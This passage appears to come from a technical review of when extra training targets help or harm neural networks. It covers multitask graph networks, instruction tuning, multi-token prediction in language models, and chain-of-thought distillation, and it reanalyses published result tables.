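*Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities* (Li, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports a case in which a larger network did not help. The data came from social networks, and each task was to predict which users belonged to a certain community. A graph neural network makes this prediction by combining information about a user with information about the users connected to them.

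They chose a pair of tasks in which learning the second hurt performance on the first, and varied the width of the network from 32 to 2,048. The table gives the F1 score on the first task, out of 100. F1 is high only if the network finds most of the members and includes few other users.

| Width | Both tasks | First task alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 24.8 | 46.3 | −21.5 |
| 64 | 25.5 | 46.3 | −20.8 |
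| 128 | 28.8 | 47.0 | −18.2 |
| 256 | 32.4 | 43.3 | −10.9 |
| 512 | 27.7 | 42.9 | −15.2 |
| 1,024 | 26.5 | 43.3 | −16.8 |
| 2,048 | 19.7 | 43.6 | −23.9 |

The loss from joint training halved as width increased to 256, then grew again. Limited capacity probably doesn't explain most of it. A network of width 64 has roughly enough room for two networks of width 32 side by side, and one network of width 32 scored 46.3 on the first task alone. The joint network never came near that score, even at a width of 2,048. A simpler type of graph network also showed negative transfer at every width.

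Li and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from the way information spreads through the graph. To compare two communities, they looked at which users someone would reach by starting from the members of each and following connections at random, with frequent returns to the start. Communities that trained well together had much more similar patterns than those that did not. This correlation does not prove that the patterns caused the harm. If the network had room for two separate solutions, training must also have failed to find them.

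The experiment shows that extra width does not always remove negative transfer, but it can't show how common such cases are, because the researchers chose the pair for its negative transfer.

### Capacity and redundancy

Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, uses information theory to work out when tasks must compete. Let Z be the output of the shared module, and suppose it can carry at most C bits of information about the input. Write I(Z; Yₜ) for the information that Z gives about the label of task t. For T tasks,

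I(Z; Y₁) + … + I(Z; Y_T) ≤ C + TC

TC, the total correlation, measures the overlap between the labels. It is the sum of their separate entropies (the average number of bits in each label) minus the entropy of all the labels together.

Suppose Z can carry one bit, and two tasks have yes-or-no labels with both answers equally likely. If the labels are independent, TC is zero and the two tasks must share Z's one bit. If the labels are always the same, TC is one bit, and one bit determines both labels. If they agree 90% of the time, TC is about 0.53 bits. Z can determine one label completely and carry 0.53 bits about the other, for a total of 1.53 bits.

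T independent tasks that need b bits each therefore require a capacity of at least T·b bits. Adding tasks without adding capacity must eventually harm some of them, unless the new labels overlap with the old ones. Khan also gives a lower limit for the total information, but it does not hold in general. For example, if Z contains only the parity of two independent yes-or-no labels, it carries one bit about the pair and none about either label on its own.

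The upper limit fits the finding that interference fell as image networks grew. It fits the translation results less well, because similar languages overlap more, which should have reduced the competition. C also doesn't explain why the number of training examples mattered, because it measures how much the module can pass on about each input. In the graph experiment, two yes-or-no labels contain at most two bits, so 2,048 features should be enough to carry them.

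Counting bits also ignores the difference between Shannon information and usable information. A single number with enough digits could encode the answers to twelve yes-or-no questions, but a linear output module couldn't extract them all. Wu's and Huang's linear models are more realistic here because they count the features an output module can extract.

In a further test, Khan added adapters, which are small sets of weights, to a frozen language model. An adapter's rank limits how many features it can add. One version used a single adapter to detect twelve emotions in text, and the other divided the same total rank among adapters for groups of similar emotions. The scores measure how well the model ranks texts for each emotion, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

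| Total rank | One shared adapter | Adapters for groups |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.708 | 0.821 |
| 12 | 0.738 | 0.805 |
| 16 | 0.734 | 0.804 |
| 24 | 0.596 | 0.809 |
| 32 | 0.682 | 0.813 |

Conflict between the tasks or unstable training seems more likely to have limited the shared adapter than a shortage of capacity. A higher rank should have helped if capacity were the main limit, but the adapter scored lower at rank 32 than at rank 8, and repeated runs differed widely at the two highest ranks. On eight standard language tasks, a shared adapter's average score barely changed, from 0.712 at rank 2 to 0.715 at rank 64. Khan expected a shared adapter to plateau early when its tasks have little in common, but that does not explain the drop between ranks 8 and 32.

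### Dividing the tasks

When tasks conflict, separating them can help more than enlarging the network. Khan's grouped adapters did better without increasing total rank. In computer vision, a few networks that each handle compatible tasks can be faster and more accurate than one large network or a separate network for every task.

Finding the right groups is difficult because the effect of a pair of tasks does not predict the effect of a larger set. Li and colleagues started with one community and added only tasks that had helped it when trained as a pair. Performance began to fall once they had added more than two. The network's width was fixed, so it may have lacked capacity for the later tasks, or the tasks may have conflicted with each other. Either way, testing extra targets one at a time and keeping all the helpful ones may still produce a worse network.

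To solve this, they trained networks on 2,000 random sets of ten tasks out of 100, recorded how well the networks did on each task when it was trained alongside each of the others, and grouped the tasks accordingly. On the YouTube social network, using 20 groups raised the average F1 score to 49.6, from 43.4 with a single shared network. The single network had as many parameters as the grouped networks combined, so the gain came from changing which tasks shared parameters.

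## Experiments with more tasks and more future tokens in language models

Researchers have tested extra targets on language models over a much wider range of sizes, from about two million to 137 billion parameters. The targets come from labelled data sets or from the training text itself, not from a stronger model, so a capacity gap between teacher and student cannot explain the results. Most of the experiments are size sweeps, which repeat the same training on models of several sizes.

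### Instruction tuning and unseen tasks

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning a model on many tasks, each phrased as an instruction such as "Translate this sentence into French", in the hope that it learns to follow instructions in general, including for kinds of task it has never practised. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, collected 62 data sets and sorted them into 12 groups of similar tasks. When they tested a model on one group, they left that whole group out of its training.

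Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on about 40 tasks, then tested them on three groups of unseen tasks. Tuning made the two largest models much better at the unseen tasks and the three smallest worse. The researchers suggested that the 40 tasks might have filled the small models' entire capacity, while the large models had room left to learn how to follow instructions.

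If capacity means storage, this is unlikely for the model with 8 billion parameters. Tuning lasted 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 246 million tokens. The vocabulary had 32,000 entries, so each token carried at most 15 bits, and all the tuning text at most 3.7 billion bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues estimated, the model could store about 29 billion bits, so the tuning text alone could not have filled it. Pretraining had presumably used much of that space, though, so tuning may have overwritten something useful.

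Two years later, in *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tuned five sizes of the T5 model, from about 80 million to 11 billion parameters, on sets of between 8 and about 1,800 tasks. They tested the tuned models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, which was not among the training tasks. Only the smallest model did best with fewer than the full set of tasks. The next size up, T5-Base, has about 250 million parameters, fewer than any model in the earlier sweep, and it was still improving at about 1,800 tasks. The number of tasks alone therefore can't explain why 40 tasks harmed a model with 8 billion parameters.

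However, the two sweeps made different comparisons. Wei and colleagues compared each model with itself before tuning, while Longpre and colleagues compared larger sets of tasks with smaller ones, starting at eight. A small model in the second sweep could therefore in principle have got worse after tuning on the first eight tasks and recovered with the rest. The starting models also differed. T5 first learned to fill gaps in text and only later to continue it, so it may have had more to gain from practice with instructions.

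The newer collection also presented its tasks differently. Some prompts contained only an instruction, and others added a few solved examples. Some tasks asked for written reasoning. Many were inverted, so that a model might have to write a question for a given answer. Longpre and colleagues also balanced how often training drew on each source. The table shows how a T5 model with 3 billion parameters performed when they removed these features one at a time. Random guessing on MMLU would score 25%.

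| Training tasks | MMLU, instruction only | MMLU, with solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full Flan Collection | 50.3% | 52.4% |
| Without written reasoning | 47.5% | 46.9% |
| Without solved examples in prompts | 47.3% | 38.7% |
| Without balancing | 45.4% | 45.8% |
| Without inverted tasks | 41.7% | 41.2% |
| Wei and colleagues' original collection | 41.4% | 34.8% |

Inverting tasks, which creates additional tasks, raised the score by about nine points. If the existing tasks had already used up the model's capacity, the score should have fallen. The choice and presentation of the tasks therefore probably contributed to the harm in the earlier small models, though nobody has repeated that sweep with only these features changed.

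The models still showed some sign of limited capacity on tasks they had practised. Every training set included the same eight tasks, and scores on these peaked when the set had around 200 tasks in total, then declined. Larger models peaked later and declined less. Competition between tasks for capacity would produce this pattern, but adding tasks may also have left less practice for each one.

### Eight tasks at two sizes

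In *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022) compared T5-Small with T5-Base on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks. They trained each model on eight tasks together and on each task separately. In one version, every task had its own output module. In the other, the tasks shared all parameters and the model wrote its answers as words.

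The paper reports that joint training lowered the small model's average score and raised the larger model's. But its averages for separate training do not match its scores for the individual tasks, so the table in this report gives averages recalculated from those scores.

| Model | Output modules | Trained separately | Trained together | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | One per task | 77.08 | 76.20 | −0.88 |
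| T5-Base | One per task | 80.07 | 79.98 | −0.09 |
| T5-Small | Shared | 74.53 | 75.55 | +1.02 |
| T5-Base | Shared | 77.85 | 79.42 | +1.57 |

The larger model benefited more from joint training, by 0.5 to 0.8 points, but joint training went from harmful to helpful because of the output modules, not the model's size.

The amount of data for each task seems to have mattered more than either. In two of the tasks, RTE and MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. RTE has about 2,500 training examples and MNLI about 390,000. Joint training raised the RTE score by 4 to 9 points in all four comparisons and lowered the MNLI score by 1 to 3. For T5-Small with a shared output module, RTE accounts for all of the average gain. Shaham and colleagues saw something similar in translation, where languages with little data gained most from the others.

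### Predicting several tokens ahead

A training text can also supply extra targets by itself. In multi-token prediction, a language model has to predict the next n tokens at each position, not just the next one. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, trained models to minimise

Lₙ = −Σₜ Σᵢ log P(xₜ₊ᵢ | x₁, …, xₜ), with i running from 1 to n

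where xₜ is the token at position t. With n = 1 this is the ordinary loss. With n = 4, a model that has read "The cat" in "The cat sat on the mat" must predict "sat", "on", "the" and "mat" without seeing any of them.

The network uses hard parameter sharing, with a large trunk and a one-layer output head for each of the n tokens. After training, the model can drop the extra heads and generate one token at a time like any other language model. To keep the number of parameters equal, Gloeckle and colleagues removed one layer from the trunk for every head they added.

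This is an unusually clean test of richer supervision because the extra targets contain no new information. The word "on", for example, is also the ordinary target one position later. Any gain or harm must therefore come from how the model learns from the text.

Gloeckle and colleagues think the extra targets help by giving more weight to important choices. If one token in a program is hard to predict and the tokens after it follow from it, the model has to anticipate that choice to predict the later tokens in advance. By their count, when the model predicts n tokens at a time, the choice gets a weight of n(n + 1)/2 in the loss and an ordinary token gets n. With n = 4, the weights are 10 and 4, so the choice counts two and a half times as much.

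They trained models of six sizes from scratch on computer code and tested them on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. The first three columns of scores give the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt. The last column shows the effect of four-token prediction when a model has 100 attempts at each problem and needs only one success.

| Parameters | One token | Two tokens | Four tokens | Value of four, one attempt | Value of four, 100 attempts |
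|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 | −0.8 | −9.8 |
| 0.6 billion | 4.7 | 4.6 | 3.0 | −1.7 | −7.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 6.8 | 7.3 | 7.4 | +0.6 | −0.9 |
| 3 billion | 11.1 | 11.8 | 12.7 | +1.6 | +0.7 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.9 | 24.7 | 26.0 | +2.1 | +1.3 |
| 13 billion | 26.0 | 30.5 | 30.5 | +4.5 | +2.2 |

Four-token prediction reduced the smallest model's correct answers by almost half and increased the largest model's by 17%. The effect changed from harmful to helpful between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters for single attempts, and between 1.3 and 3 billion for 100 attempts. With 100 attempts on HumanEval, another set of programming problems, the change also came between 1.3 and 3 billion. All the models trained on at least 91 billion tokens. If the larger models trained on more tokens than the smaller ones, part of the trend comes from the data and not the size.

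Even a large model can be given too many extra targets. For models with 7 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of code, accuracy on MBPP rose from 30.0% when they were trained to predict one future token to 33.8% with four, then fell to 30.7% with eight. Models of the same size that read and wrote single bytes (roughly, characters) gained much more. Their accuracy rose from 19.3% with one byte to 32.3% with eight, then fell to 23.0% with 32.

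On ordinary text, the turning point may be higher or may not exist. Models with 7 billion parameters did no better on multiple-choice tests when trained to predict two future tokens instead of one, and did slightly worse when trained to predict four. They wrote somewhat better summaries in both cases.

A turning point like this is a problem for developers, who often test methods on a small model first. *KORMo* (2025), which presents a Korean and English model with 10.8 billion parameters, describes tests of multi-token prediction on a model with about 1 billion. In Gloeckle and colleagues' experiments, the effect was close to changing sign at that size, so a small trial would be a poor guide to how the method affects the full model.

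### Small models that gain

In two narrower tests by Gloeckle and colleagues, the weaker models were the ones that benefited. The first tested copying. The researchers trained models on children's stories, then replaced the characters' names in the test stories with random two-token names. Once a name has appeared, a model that sees its first token again can find the second by looking back. Among models with up to 30 million parameters (not counting token embeddings), those trained to predict two tokens were far better at this than those trained to predict one. The advantage was gone at 100 million parameters, and in larger models the extra target slightly hurt performance.

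The researchers think the second target teaches a model to carry information from one place in the text to another. Once a model has learned to copy, it can do the task with next-token prediction alone. When they trained the models mostly on books, which forced them to learn copying early, the advantage disappeared for all but the two smallest models.

The second test was a kind of algebra, with training expressions of up to five operations. Here, replacing next-token prediction with multi-token prediction improved accuracy more than enlarging the model from 30 million to 100 million parameters did.

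These results resemble those with Gülçehre and Bengio's Pentomino hints, which also helped most where a network would not have learned the useful features without them. Solving programming problems takes many skills, and a small model that uses its capacity to predict distant tokens may learn the other skills less well. So the same kind of extra target can help a small model with one skill but lower its score on a broader test.

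### Larger units in an artificial language

In *Over-Tokenized Transformer*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of harder targets from that of richer inputs. They generated 20 million sentences from an artificial grammar with three characters and trained two 12-layer models on them. The larger model had 85 million parameters and was six times as wide as the smaller, which had 2.4 million. They scored each model by the share of its generated sentences that obeyed the grammar.

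The models first read and wrote single characters. The researchers then grouped the characters into units of three, which gives 27 possible units. The larger model improved and the smaller one got worse.

They next changed the inputs and the targets separately. When the models read units of three characters but still predicted one character, both improved. When they read single characters and had to predict the next three as one unit, the larger model improved and the smaller one got worse. In this second version, the models kept just the first character of each prediction when generating text, so the other two served only as extra targets.

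The experiment supports the idea that a small model can lack the capacity for extra targets, since the two networks had the same depth and the same training sentences. It also shows that the harm came from what the small model had to predict, not from the larger units themselves. But the researchers did not vary the amount of training, and a narrow network may just learn more slowly. They describe the small model as underfitting, meaning that it had not yet learned even its training data well. Two model sizes are also too few to show at what size the extra targets stop being harmful.

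### Changing the number of targets during training

If small models struggle because the task is too hard at the start, introducing the extra targets gradually should help. Aynetdinov and Akbik (2025), in *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models*, tried this with models of 1.3 and 3 billion parameters. Their forward curriculum began with predicting one token and added another at regular intervals, up to four. A reverse curriculum began with four and ended with one.

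Some models were trained on ordinary subword tokens and others on bytes. The table gives the loss on new text, in bits per byte (lower is better), for the versions with the simplest output heads.

| Training | 1.3 billion, subwords | 3 billion, subwords | 1.3 billion, bytes | 3 billion, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One throughout | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| Four throughout | 1.19 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
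| From one to four | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| From four to one | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.06 |

With subwords, both curricula were better than predicting four tokens throughout, but neither matched ordinary training. With bytes, the forward curriculum made results worse, and the reverse one slightly beat ordinary training. Four bytes are much easier to predict than four subwords. The training text had about 3.5 bytes per subword, so the byte models predicted about one subword ahead, while the subword models predicted four.

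The success of the reverse curriculum suggests that a difficult start was not the main problem. The extra targets did less harm when training ended without them. Similarly, in Cho and Hariharan's experiments, a teacher helped only if the student stopped imitating it early. During the last part of training, the network may have turned features for predicting distant tokens into features for predicting the next one. The reverse curriculum also had an advantage on this test because it ended by training the network on exactly what the test measured.

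Aynetdinov and Akbik repeated the comparison at 1.3 billion parameters with 10 billion tokens of better text. Ordinary training still gave the lowest loss, and the reverse curriculum came close. Accurate extra heads let a model draft several tokens at once and generate text up to three times as fast, but after a reverse curriculum the extra heads are nearly useless for this.

### Room, interference and training length

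The sweep on code fits the idea that small models lack capacity. Predicting a second token barely reduced the performance of the two smallest models, while predicting four reduced it a lot. But the four-token models also had three fewer layers in their trunks, which might matter more in a small network. The curriculum experiments make this a less likely cause, at least from 1.3 billion parameters up. Some models in those experiments had simple extra heads that left the trunk intact, and they did about as badly with four tokens as the models with fewer trunk layers.

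Huang, Zhu and colleagues also cited limited capacity to explain why predicting a second token did not help a model trained on ordinary text. The model had 1.3 billion parameters but used only about 260 million of them for any one token. Adding the second token with the standard method changed its average score on five tests from 51.0% to 50.8%. A version that predicts the two tokens in order, using the first as an input for the second, scored 51.1%.

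The same version helped more after the researchers gave the model a huge table of input units for pairs and triples of tokens. Adding the second target then raised the average score from 52.4% to 53.7%, although the next-token loss got slightly worse. The table held 13 billion parameters, but the model looked up only a few entries at a time, so the table added hardly any computation. A network's ability to use an extra target can therefore depend on the features it receives as well as on the size of its main layers.

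Interference between the targets during training is another possible cause. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, divides the training signal from the extra heads into two parts. The useful part pulls each head towards the model's own next-token predictions. The other part is mostly noise and interferes with learning both the next token and the later ones. Teoh found that this interference grows with scale, whereas a lack of capacity should matter less in larger models. Larger models could still gain overall if the useful part grows faster than the noise. Teoh's remedy is to train only on the useful part, which requires changing one line of code.

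The amount of training could explain some of the remaining differences. In multi-token prediction, every extra target has about as many examples as the main one, so a shortage of data affects them all. Huang, Zhu and colleagues tried a simpler way to predict a second token, without extra layers. It lagged well behind ordinary training at first but overtook it after about 200 billion tokens, both in a model with 7 billion parameters and in the smaller one that had supposedly lacked capacity. The final gains were tiny, with the smaller model's loss falling from 2.554 to 2.549. A slow start would also help explain why Aynetdinov and Akbik saw harm at 3 billion parameters, where Gloeckle and colleagues saw a gain. Aynetdinov and Akbik's main runs used 1.7 billion tokens, less than a fiftieth as many as Gloeckle and colleagues used.

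With still more training, the advantage can shrink again. For Gloeckle and colleagues' models with 7 billion parameters, the gain on MBPP fell from 3.8 points after 200 billion tokens to 2.4 after a trillion. On school mathematics problems, two-token prediction did better than next-token prediction after 200 billion tokens of text but worse after 500 billion. An extra target may slow a model down early in training, help it for a while, and then hurt it once the model has learned all it can from that target. If larger models get through the first stage sooner, an experiment that trains every size equally could show harm in small models that have enough capacity for the extra target.

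## Experiments with written reasoning as training data

The extra targets in multi-token prediction come from the training text itself, but a worked solution from a stronger model adds new information and can be hundreds of times as long as the answer. Training a student to write such solutions is called chain-of-thought distillation, and developers have released many small models that learned to reason this way. In these experiments, capacity mostly means the number of parameters, though a few experiments also compare students of the same size with different prior skill.

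### Two ways to train on a rationale

In the usual procedure, a teacher solves problems with known answers and writes out its reasoning. The researchers discard solutions with a wrong final answer, and the student learns to reproduce the rest. For a question x, a rationale r and an answer y, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, write the loss as

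L = −Σ log P(r, y | x)

where the sum runs over the training examples. The student sees the teacher's text but not its probabilities. Each term can be split into two parts:

log P(r, y | x) = log P(r | x) + log P(y | x, r)

The student learns to write the rationale from the question, and the answer from both the question and the rationale. After training, it has to write its own rationale first, and a mistake in it can make the answer wrong.

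Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, made the rationale a separate target instead:

L = −Σ [log P(y | x) + λ·log P(r | x)]

where λ sets the weight of the rationale. A marker at the start of the input tells the student which of the two to write. In use, it writes only the answer, so the rationale is an extra target, like the attributes in the bird network.

Hsieh and colleagues compared the two methods on a T5 model with 220 million parameters, using rationales from PaLM, which has 540 billion. In the first two tests, the T5 model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

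| Test | Answers only | Rationale, then answer | Rationale as separate target |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 88.4% | 88.9% | 89.5% |
| ANLI | 43.6% | 43.5% | 49.6% |
| Commonsense questions | 62.2% | 61.4% | 63.3% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 62.6% | 63.0% | 65.5% |

Training the model to write the rationale before the answer made almost no difference on average, while using the rationale as a separate target helped on all four tests. In 2022, two groups, one including Namgyu Ho and the other Lucie Charlotte Magister, had trained small models to write the rationale first. Hsieh and colleagues note that both groups also saw cases where this made the answers worse.

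The separate target also helped T5 models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters. The results showed no sign of the capacity gap that image classifiers show when trained on a strong teacher's probabilities. The small student did slightly worse on all four tests when the rationales came from a 20-billion-parameter model instead of PaLM. PaLM was about 2,500 times the student's size, but its rationales for these tests were short.

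### Rationales after the answer

A student that does not have to write the rationale before answering may not need to learn the reasoning at all. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) tested this in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* with three small students and a 7-billion-parameter teacher. They placed the rationale before or after the answer, and in some versions scrambled its words. In another version they kept only the few words that had most strongly influenced a model's answer. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of commonsense questions.

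| Training text | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.8% | 67.1% | 66.7% |
| Rationale, then answer | 67.7% | 71.4% | 70.5% |
| Answer, then rationale | 70.7% | 75.5% | 73.2% |
| Scrambled rationale, then answer | 36.4% | 34.5% | 27.2% |
| Answer, then scrambled rationale | 70.1% | 74.2% | 71.6% |
| Answer, then key words | 72.5% | 76.4% | 73.7% |

All three students did best when the rationale came after the answer, and scrambling its words in that position lowered their scores by at most 1.6 points. The gain must therefore have come from the words rather than their order. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder would pitch a baseball faster, the teacher's rationale links "bodybuilders" with "strength", and a student can learn that link even from a scrambled sentence.

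Students trained with a scrambled rationale before the answer did very badly. On one of the three tests, where each question has two options and guessing would score 50%, they scored between 21% and 45%, so they must often have failed to give a valid answer. When Wadhwa and colleagues instead blanked out most of a rationale placed before the answer, the students often kept writing blanks until they reached the length limit.

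Writing a rationale before the answer could help partly because it gives the model extra computation. To test this, the researchers trained GPT-2 on text with a fixed number of meaningless tokens before the answer. Accuracy rose with up to about 11 tokens and then fell, and it never matched the accuracy from training with real rationales.

Despite these results, students may still benefit from reasoning before they answer. The teacher knew the correct answer when it wrote the rationales, and the baseball rationale begins with "The answer is B because". A student that learned to imitate it would choose its answer before giving any reasons, even in the version with the rationale first. Commonsense questions also rarely need intermediate results, whereas the final answer to a long calculation depends on them.

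### Long and short solutions at ten sizes

Newer reasoning models write much longer solutions, in which they try several approaches and check their own work. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, researchers fine-tuned ten student models on solutions to competition problems from MATH, whose training set contains 7,500. One comparison used long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, and short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size. Another used ordinary solutions from teachers with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. In each comparison, the researchers kept only the problems that both teachers had solved.

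The scores are averages over five mathematics tests. The last column is the score with the large teacher minus the score with the small one.

| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | Long minus short | Large minus small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 | +0.3 |
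| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 58.2 | 54.3 | +3.8 | +4.3 |

In both families, students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, and larger ones did better with long solutions. The evidence for the small students is fairly solid. The student with 1.5 billion parameters scored lower with long solutions than with short ones, by 10.7 points on MATH, which has 5,000 test problems, and by 7.9 points on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school word problems.

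The steady rise with size is less certain than it looks, partly because the results for the larger students depend on far fewer problems. Two of the five tests, the AIME and AMC competitions, have only 30 and 40 problems but count as much as the others in the average. Most of the 1.7-point advantage at 7 billion parameters comes from two AIME problems. At 32 billion, nine AIME problems and nine AMC problems account for 10.5 of the 13.7 points. The 32-billion student was also the same model that wrote the short solutions, so it could learn little from them.

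Prior training mattered as well as size. A 1.5-billion-parameter model already specialised in mathematics lost much less from long solutions than the general model of the same size, and it gained more from the large teacher. Models that had not yet learned to follow instructions generally had larger gaps than those that had. The researchers suspect that small students struggle because they know too little mathematics, which is a limit of prior skill rather than size.

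The tokens that became more likely after training on long solutions were mostly stylistic, such as "wait" and "But". The student models' answers averaged about 3,400 tokens, compared with 600 after training on short solutions, and some models repeated the same thoughts without stopping.

As a remedy, the researchers mixed one part long solutions with four parts short ones. The Qwen student with 3 billion parameters then scored 45.9, compared with 40.3 when trained on long solutions alone and 43.4 on short ones alone. Mixing solutions from the large and small teachers in the same proportion gave 45.8.

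### Comparison with the student before training

These scores don't show whether the training helped. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiments with the published data and also tested each student before training. Most of the students had got worse. They could already solve mathematics problems and follow instructions, and training on a few thousand solutions from another model damaged these abilities more than it improved them. The Llama scores hint at similar damage. After training on the large teacher's solutions, the 8-billion-parameter student averaged 25.6, while the 3-billion-parameter student averaged 32.8.

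Kajitsuka and colleagues also found a problem with the mixing experiment. The mixed training used ten times as many solutions per update, so the student received a tenth as many updates. They trained a 7-billion-parameter student on the large teacher's solutions alone, with the same number of solutions per update as the mixed training, and it did at least as well as the student trained on the mixture. Fewer updates probably just left more of the student's original skill intact. They checked this only for the mixture of large and small teachers. The mixture of long and short solutions had the same flaw, but nobody seems to have repeated that experiment with equal numbers of updates.

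Their third objection is to keeping only the problems that both teachers had solved. This makes the comparison of solutions fairer, but it removes one of the main advantages of a strong teacher, which can solve more problems and harder ones. Anyone training a student in practice would use all of the strong teacher's correct solutions.

For their own tests, they chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, on which the teachers outscored the students by at least 30 points on average. Most tasks had 150 training problems and 100 test problems, and the training data included every correct solution from each teacher. The averages in the table were calculated from the scores for each of the 15 tasks. The scores before training include the training problems.

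| Student | Before training | 14-billion teacher | 72-billion teacher | Short solutions | Long solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.3 | 49.7 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 48.7 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.9 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
| 3 billion | 48.0 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| 7 billion | 66.9 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

Here the training helped a great deal. With all four teachers, the student with 1.5 billion parameters gained the most (32 to 35 points), while the smallest student gained 22 to 26 and the largest 12 to 16. The gain therefore rose and then fell with the student's size, as it did for the invented bird networks. The largest student had less room to improve, though. The experiment also did not include students trained on answers alone, so some of the gain may come from practising the tasks and not from the rationales.

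The researchers looked for a capacity gap by identifying tasks where the weaker teacher produced better students at the smallest sizes, but this advantage shrank or reversed as the students grew. When the teachers differed in size, 8 of the 11 tasks where training had reliably helped showed this pattern. When the teachers differed in the length of their solutions, 2 of 10 did.

Eight out of 11 is weak evidence because each result comes from a single training run, and with 100 test problems chance alone can easily move a score by five points. Even if two teachers were equally good for the smallest student, the weaker one would come out ahead about half the time. The researchers repeated four tasks with different random seeds and found no reliable capacity gap, but none of the four was among the eight. The averages show a gap only for the smallest student, which scored 4.4 points lower with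 the 72-billion-parameter teacher than with the 14-billion-parameter one.

A much stronger teacher still usually gave better or equal results, mainly because it supplied more correct solutions. In one task, the student adds the missing closing brackets to a sequence. The 72-billion-parameter teacher solved 90 of the 150 training problems, and the 14-billion-parameter teacher solved 49. Their students' scores differed by 18.5 points on average. When the researchers kept only the problems that both teachers had solved, the difference shrank to about 3 points.

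The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original one. Students with up to 3 billion parameters scored lower after training on long solutions to a few thousand mathematics problems than after training on short solutions to the same problems. The gap arose because the long solutions did more damage, not because the short ones taught more. The puzzle tests don't contradict this claim, because their solutions were never very long. Students of the long-solution teacher wrote 340 to 450 tokens on average, compared with 240 to 300 for the other students, whereas the lengths in the mathematics experiment differed by a factor of six.

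### More long solutions

A few thousand long solutions may be too few. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine student models on between 8,000 and 220,000 long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and compared each student's performance before and after training.

All nine student models got worse after training on 8,000 solutions. Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters fell from 50% to 45% on three mathematics tests, and Gemma 3 with 1 billion fell to about a quarter of its original accuracy. With more data the models began to recover, and larger ones recovered sooner. The 14-billion-parameter model was well above its starting accuracy after 16,000 solutions and reached 66% after 32,000. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had only just passed its starting accuracy at 32,000. Two of the smallest models were still below their starting accuracy after 220,000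 solutions. Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters had dropped from 14% to 11%, and Gemma from 24% to 15%.

The students in *Small Models Struggle* trained on only 5,383 long solutions, so they were probably still in this early slump. The 1.5-billion student lost more from long solutions than any other in that experiment, but here a student of the same size recovered once it had about six times as much data. Even smaller students may have a more lasting problem. They had either learned all they could from 220,000 solutions or needed even more.

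Luo and colleagues think the slump happens because students learn the style of long reasoning before its substance. After training on 8,000 solutions, the share of the Qwen students' answers containing reflection, such as a remark about checking a step, rose from below 5% to about 75%. In the two students they describe in detail, answers with reflection were about 2,000 tokens longer than those without.

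Longer answers also leave more room for mistakes to build up. With a 1% chance of an uncorrected mistake at each step, a 60-step solution is right only 55% of the time. To test this, the researchers gave the students arithmetic problems with 5 to 15 operations. After training on 8,000 long solutions, the student with 7 billion parameters wrote answers of about 3,600 tokens, up from 600, and its accuracy dropped by 30%, but recovered with more training data. The student with 1.5 billion parameters repeatedly made similar mistakes after training on 8,000 solutions, while a model trained on 64,000 checked its steps more effectively.

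Too many updates cannot be the whole reason the students in Kajitsuka and colleagues' tests got worse, because Luo and colleagues' students presumably made far more updates on the larger data sets and ended up better. Training repeatedly on a small set of solutions may do more damage than training on many different ones.

### Solutions close to the student's own

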